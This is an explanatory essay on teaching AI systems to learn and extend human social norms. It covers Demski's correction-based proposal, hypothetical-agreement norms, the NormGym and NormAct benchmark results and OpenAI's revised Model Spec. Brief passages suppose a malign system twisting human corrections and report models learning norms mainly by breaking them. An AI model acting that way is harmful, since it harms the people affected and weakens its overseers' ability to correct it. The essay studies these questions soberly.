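One critic objected that our norms are meant for humans, with human habits, morals and limitations, and work only because everyone around us is human too. He thought they would fail in a society of octopuses, even if the octopuses studied humans to understand the rules better. He suggested, as an example he admitted might not be great, that our norms may depend on a certain balance between people's ability to spread ideas and their ability to resist them. AI could upset that balance, for instance when used to lobby governments.

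The speaker saw some merit in this but thought it would apply strongly only once AI systems ran most of the economy. In the near to medium term, they would mostly help humans with existing tasks, for which we already have laws and norms to use or extend. If that went well, which the speaker called a big "if", people could control the later transition more carefully and adjust the norms as they went. In a sharper transition, the critic's concerns would be very relevant, though the speaker thought learning preferences would be even harder. Even if one company built transformative AI first, the speaker would recommend introducing it gradually into well-understood and well-governed roles.

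Introducing AI gradually deals with part of the problem, because people can react to small harms before large ones become possible. But this depends on the people who deploy AI, and norm-following itself does not make them go slowly. Another commenter doubted that societies can redesign their roles and norms under pressure. The commenter argued that China failed to design new institutions in time when European industrial powers confronted it, and went through decades of conflict. The social sciences have advanced since then, but AI is a harder challenge.

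It is also unclear who should decide on the new norms. The speaker wanted AI systems to propose revisions, point out conflicts between existing rules, and get consent from the relevant human body before acting on any change. A third commenter asked how that body should vote. Under majority rule, 60% of the public could approve a norm of exploiting the other 40%, but if unanimity were required, the system might never get an answer. The speaker hoped that fair and open deliberation would produce moral progress, as democracies already do very roughly. That depends on human politics, and a system that stops to ask for consent would have to wait for the outcome.

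### Do learned values extrapolate any better?

Shah had listed the need for new norms as one of the problems that successful value learning would avoid. In a separate discussion, about narrow value learning, a commenter asked him how a system could work out what different resources are worth in a novel situation without a rough idea of what people would ultimately use them for. Shah conceded that the system would need some idea of people's final aims. He expected it to predict at least that we don't want to die, that we probably want happiness rather than suffering, and that we would like conscious experience to continue. He still didn't think it could turn this into a function to maximise.

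The same presumably goes for norms. To guess whether people would forbid something new, it helps to know what they are afraid of losing. In the fire example, the ban on entering protects the residents, who want the door broken down.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the best case that values extrapolate. He admits that values have a similar problem, since people care about many things without ever getting a chance to show it, and the problem gets worse as an AI becomes able to influence more of those things. But he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this from more basic things the cousin surely values, such as health.

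On de Font-Reaulx's account, the value of an outcome is its value in itself plus the difference it makes to the chances of other things the person values. Suppose Miriam rates having the flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine then changes her expected value from −2 to −0.5, so being vaccinated is worth 1.5 to her even if she gets nothing else out of it. A system that knew this reason could work out what she would think of a new pill against flu, but a system that recorded only that she likes being vaccinated could not. De Font-Reaulx argues that the same reasoning applies to unprecedented catastrophes, because they would destroy things that people are already known to care about.

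This seems right about scorpions and about most catastrophes. It helps less when a new technology trades one basic value against another, or when people's beliefs are wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether an AI should help a person smoke if he wants to only because he believes smoking is harmless. The method also needs a way to learn the basic values, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to that step.

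An experiment described in Shah's newsletter suggests that the advantage depends on conditions. Rohan Choudhury, Gokul Swamy and colleagues had a simulated robot car share the road with a human driver. One version of the car inferred a reward function for the driver and used it to predict the driver's actions, while another predicted the actions directly with a neural network. Inferring the reward took less data and held up better when conditions differed from those in training. Direct prediction did better with enough data, and much better when the driver departed far enough from how the first version assumed people pursue rewards.

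Some new norms can't be worked out from values, however well a system knows those values. If delivery drones fill the sky over a city, somebody will have to choose which side they pass each other on, just as people once had to choose a side of the road.

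## Extending norms to new cases: proposals and tests, 2020–2026

An AI system may have to act before people have chosen a new norm, even where the choice has to be theirs. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that systems learn how people correct their own judgments about what is right. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have proposed that systems work out which norms the people affected would agree to. The experiments of 2026 tested whether AI agents can learn an unfamiliar norm that a community already has, which is a more basic ability.

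### Learning from correction at every level

Demski (2020), in *Learning Normativity*, takes language as his main example. Native speakers can usually tell correct usage from incorrect, but nobody can state all the rules of English, and the rules people can state have exceptions. A child can't simply copy what is common, because people make mistakes when they speak, and dictionaries contain errors too. Almost everyone learns the language anyway. Demski thinks norms in general are like this. Behaviour, explicit rules and approval all carry information about what is correct, but none of them defines it.

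A system that learned norms this way would treat any feedback as possibly wrong. It might learn that a person's feedback gets worse right before lunch, or that people who call something "weird" often mean "unusual" but sometimes mean "bad". To learn this, it needs a way to interpret feedback, and its designers may have got that wrong too. So Demski wants people to be able to correct the system's interpretation, the way it learned to interpret, and so on without end. Armstrong had argued that the right prior assumptions would avoid his impossibility result. Demski replies that someone must still specify those assumptions, and he would rather the system learned them too.

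People can't give separate feedback at infinitely many levels, so lessons from one level have to carry over to others. Demski also wants people to be able to criticise how a system reached an answer when they can't fault the answer itself. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) explains why this is hard to formalise. The system's hypotheses would include claims about which hypotheses to trust, so its trust in a hypothesis could depend on its trust in that same hypothesis.

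Demski does not discuss actions that no norm covers, but his proposal implies an approach to them. The system would extend the pattern of people's past corrections to the new case, roughly as a speaker can judge a sentence nobody has said before, and would treat its answer as provisional. A commenter suggested that rules for language would work better if usage did not change, and mentioned the Académie française, which has to keep adapting its rules for French. Demski answered that the problem would remain even if English stopped changing today, but that people's considered views about language would probably include that it should adapt. A system that learned those views would know something about how norms ought to change. Shah feared that norm-following systems would lack this knowledge.

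### A first algorithm and its problems

Demski's first attempt at an algorithm builds on the quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the options that look best instead of always picking the top one. The options come from a "safe" distribution, in which they rarely lead to catastrophe, and a value function ranks them. The quantilizer then picks at random from the top fraction q of that distribution. Suppose one option in a million is catastrophic and q is 1%. In the worst case, all the catastrophic options rank in the top 1%, and the chance of picking one is one in 10,000. In general, if the risk under the safe distribution is ε, the quantilizer's risk is at most ε/q, however wrong the value function is.

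Demski's version learns these three ingredients too. Each candidate contains an output, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction. The system repeatedly draws three candidates, takes one ingredient from each, and uses these ingredients to select new candidates, until the mix of candidates stops changing. People can then give feedback on any ingredient at any level.

Demski thought the biggest problem was that the system translates each piece of feedback into a permanent update, so it can't reinterpret old feedback as it learns more. Making such reinterpretation possible was much of the point of the proposal. He also worried that harmful candidates in the starting mix could select innocent-looking but deadly successors and then disappear, leaving nothing for later feedback to correct.

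Novel situations also make ε harder to estimate, and the bound is only as reliable as that estimate. One way to get a safe distribution is to model what people do, but there is no record of how people use an action that has only just become possible.

The wider proposal also assumes that people can see enough of a system's reasoning to criticise it, and that the system starts out benign, since a malign one could twist the corrections. In a 2021 review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman's approval, Jérémy added that a system that judges its own learning would depend heavily on its starting assumptions. Such systems might not all reach the same conclusions about norms, so two of them could receive identical corrections and still extend them differently to a new case.

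Shah gave his opinion of the proposal in early 2021. He doubted that people can give good feedback at arbitrarily high levels, because in abstract thinking they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also worried that the idealised algorithm received all its feedback at once, because he thought people needed to give it as they went along. This seems especially important for novel situations, since nobody can give feedback in advance on an action nobody has thought of. Shah wasn't convinced that systems need to learn at every level, and thought we would probably be fine with a system that had a decent notion of being helpful or corrigible. This target is about as modest as the one he set in 2019, though he did not put it in terms of norms.

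### Norms that people would agree to

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) develops an idea that came up in Singapore in 2022, norms for social roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and an assistant should help its user without harming other people. The people affected would negotiate these standards. A good assistant also wouldn't assume that someone's preferences in one context carry over to another. It would help with a hard choice without pretending to know the best option.

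They argue that common training methods already work somewhat like this. When developers ask people to compare two chatbot answers, they usually ask which is more helpful, truthful or harmless. The raters apply a standard, which may differ from what they would want for themselves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that where people have not agreed on a norm, systems could follow the one those people would hypothetically agree on. They think this will generally be necessary because actual agreements are always incomplete, and that it would also save a lot of negotiating. But imagining an agreement wouldn't settle which side delivery drones should pass on, since people would accept either.

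Tracing an epidemic through private messages is a harder case. People who fear the disease and people who fear surveillance might settle for limited access with safeguards, but a system must know what each group wants and how much each would give up to predict that compromise. This brings back the problem of inferring values from behaviour. It is probably milder here, since a system doesn't need to know people's exact utility functions to predict that they would reject a plan likely to kill them all.

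A system also has to know what counts as a fair agreement, because it could predict everyone's wishes perfectly and still go wrong by using the wrong procedure. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention two possible tests: that everyone gains relative to a fair starting point, or that nobody could reasonably reject the grounds for the agreement. They lean towards the second but leave the choice open. In one example, they suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto over an AI that writes copyrighted stories, even though most users would enjoy it and a simple majority would therefore allow it.

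Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems may need explicit theories of moral reasoning for questions "increasingly far afield from past human experience", so that people can check long chains of reasoning. They doubted that imitating human judgments would be enough, partly because the language models of the time struggled with nuanced cases. One theory they cite lists arguments, records which ones attack which, and computes the sets of arguments that someone could defend together. In the epidemic case, "read the messages, because it will save lives" and "leave them alone, because they are private" attack each other. Unless a further argument breaks the tie, the method produces two defensible sets, each containing one of these arguments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want systems to keep such alternatives open to avoid dogmatism. That seems wise, but the system would still need a default rule to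 follow while people decide.

### NormGym

Both proposals depend on systems that can learn the norms people already have. Shah had argued that norms should be learnable because people learn them readily. In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested models for what they call normative competence, the ability to infer what a community enforces and adjust one's behaviour to it. They invented 50 arbitrary norms so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering familiar etiquette.

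An AI agent enters a simulated place, such as a café or a clothing shop, laid out as a grid. It has a simple task, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Five to nine scripted characters pursue their own tasks under the same hidden norm, and at least one of them breaks it. The simulation doesn't block violations, but it marks the offender for one step with a red X that everyone can see.

The norms fall into four families. Access norms restrict where an agent may go, such as which door it may leave by. Procedure norms govern how or when it may move, for example only on certain turns. Coordination norms prescribe the shape of a queue, such as a zigzag or a staircase. Allocation norms govern who may use shared resources, such as which seats are open to each social group, indicated by shirt colour.

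The newcomer has 200 steps to learn, and at each step it records its current belief about the norm. Li and colleagues then freeze the belief and test the newcomer in 300 new episodes. Half use the layout it learned on, with new starting positions and goals, and half use layouts it has not seen. In every episode, the shortest route to the goals breaks the norm. An episode counts as a success only if the newcomer finishes the task without breaking the norm.

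The table gives the percentage of successful episodes on seen layouts.

| Norm family | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 69.4 | 69.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Procedure | 48.5 | 45.5 | 84.8 | 100.0 |
| Coordination | 66.7 | 20.8 | 91.7 | 88.0 |
| Allocation | 30.3 | 48.5 | 84.8 | 67.0 |
| All | 55.3 | 44.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did best overall, completing 95.7% of its task goals when violations didn't count. Its success rate fell only slightly on unseen layouts, to 51.3%, which was six fewer successes in 150 episodes. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 24.0% on seen layouts, and four small open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. Anthropic and OpenAI already have stronger public models than those tested, so the scores may be out of date.

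OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled its score when Li and colleagues told it the norm. It could usually follow a norm it knew, so most of its failures came from not working out the norm. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random sample of 25, which gave about four attempts per norm. The human figure counts only the best result for each norm, so it shows that the tasks are solvable, but typical human performance was presumably lower.

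### Learning by breaking the rule

The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models went on breaking the norm. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw someone else's, and hardly at all after they saw others comply.

At one point GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves without a penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol kept its belief until it received a penalty for a move of its own.

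The set-up may explain part of this. A model kept a permanent record of violations but could see only the last ten steps in full, so evidence of compliance soon dropped out of view. Still, ten steps would have contained about 30 of those 173 moves on average, which should have been enough.

Learning a norm mainly by breaking it is a poor fit for Shah's goal of avoiding catastrophe, since the system would have to cause the disaster first. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

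Telling a norm from a habit is a general problem in norm inference, but Li and colleagues found some evidence that the models can do it. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the scripted characters an extra habit that nobody punished. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight.

Li and colleagues also tried to train the ability into a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, training it on 33 of the norms and testing it on the other 17. Before training, the model never succeeded. Training it to judge other agents' moves made no difference, and training it to choose permissible moves raised its success rate to 2.0%. Doing both raised the rate to 13.7%, or seven of 51 episodes, but the model still almost never revised its belief after watching others. Larger models might gain more from such training, but Li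 and colleagues did not test that.

### Familiar norms that nobody mentions

A model may also fail to apply a norm it has learned. In *NormAct*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 550 simulated everyday scenes, such as crossing a road or returning a shared object. The instructions stated the goal but not the norm. The models reached the goal in 67.4% of trials but followed the norm in only 24.7%. They never washed a used dish or returned a shared object without a prompt. Stating the rule raised compliance to 63.8%.

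Retrieving general norms from a large database raised Gemini 3 Pro's compliance only from 21.6% to 24.5%. Describing the relevant objects and people in the scene, without mentioning any norm, raised it to 67.1%. The model apparently had the knowledge but failed to identify what in the scene made it relevant. A system that is supposed to stop and ask about new situations could fail in the same way.

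### New rooms and new kinds of action

NormGym and NormAct test whether a system can learn or apply an existing norm. Opus 5's performance dropped only slightly on unseen layouts, which is encouraging, but the norm still applies there, so there is a right answer. A rule about queueing in a café also covers queueing in a post office, but it doesn't settle whether an AI customer may send a thousand copies of itself to the counter.

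NormGym's norms also never change, and its agents can only move or wait, so they can't ask anyone about a doubtful case. Arbitrary norms were a sensible way to test learning from social evidence. But a zigzag queue, unlike the ban on entering someone's flat, has no purpose that could guide an agent in a new case. So even a perfect score on NormGym would not show that a system can extend norms well. A low score would still count against a system, because one that hasn't learned the existing norms has little to extend.

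Researchers could test the missing ability by introducing a new kind of action halfway through a simulation of a community. They could then score the newcomer on whether it waits, asks, or correctly anticipates what the community decides.

### OpenAI's reliance on judgment

Developers already have to give their models some guidance for cases that no instruction covers. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. The company wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) that models need to understand human intentions and values to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". It reorganised the Spec around faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec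 Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant social and professional norms.

Norms are thus only one part of OpenAI's approach, which also relies on broader values to fill the gaps and keeps firm safety boundaries. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on human oversight, under which models should remain correctable and not evade monitoring or shutdown. This is close to Shah's division between learning what to do and learning what not to do, except that OpenAI writes the most important prohibitions itself rather than leaving its models to infer them from a community.

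The Model Spec describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's statement that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, called the document solid overall but thought that several considerations already settled the answers to many of its new examples, so these examples didn't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the examples will help least in novel situations where the values conflict.
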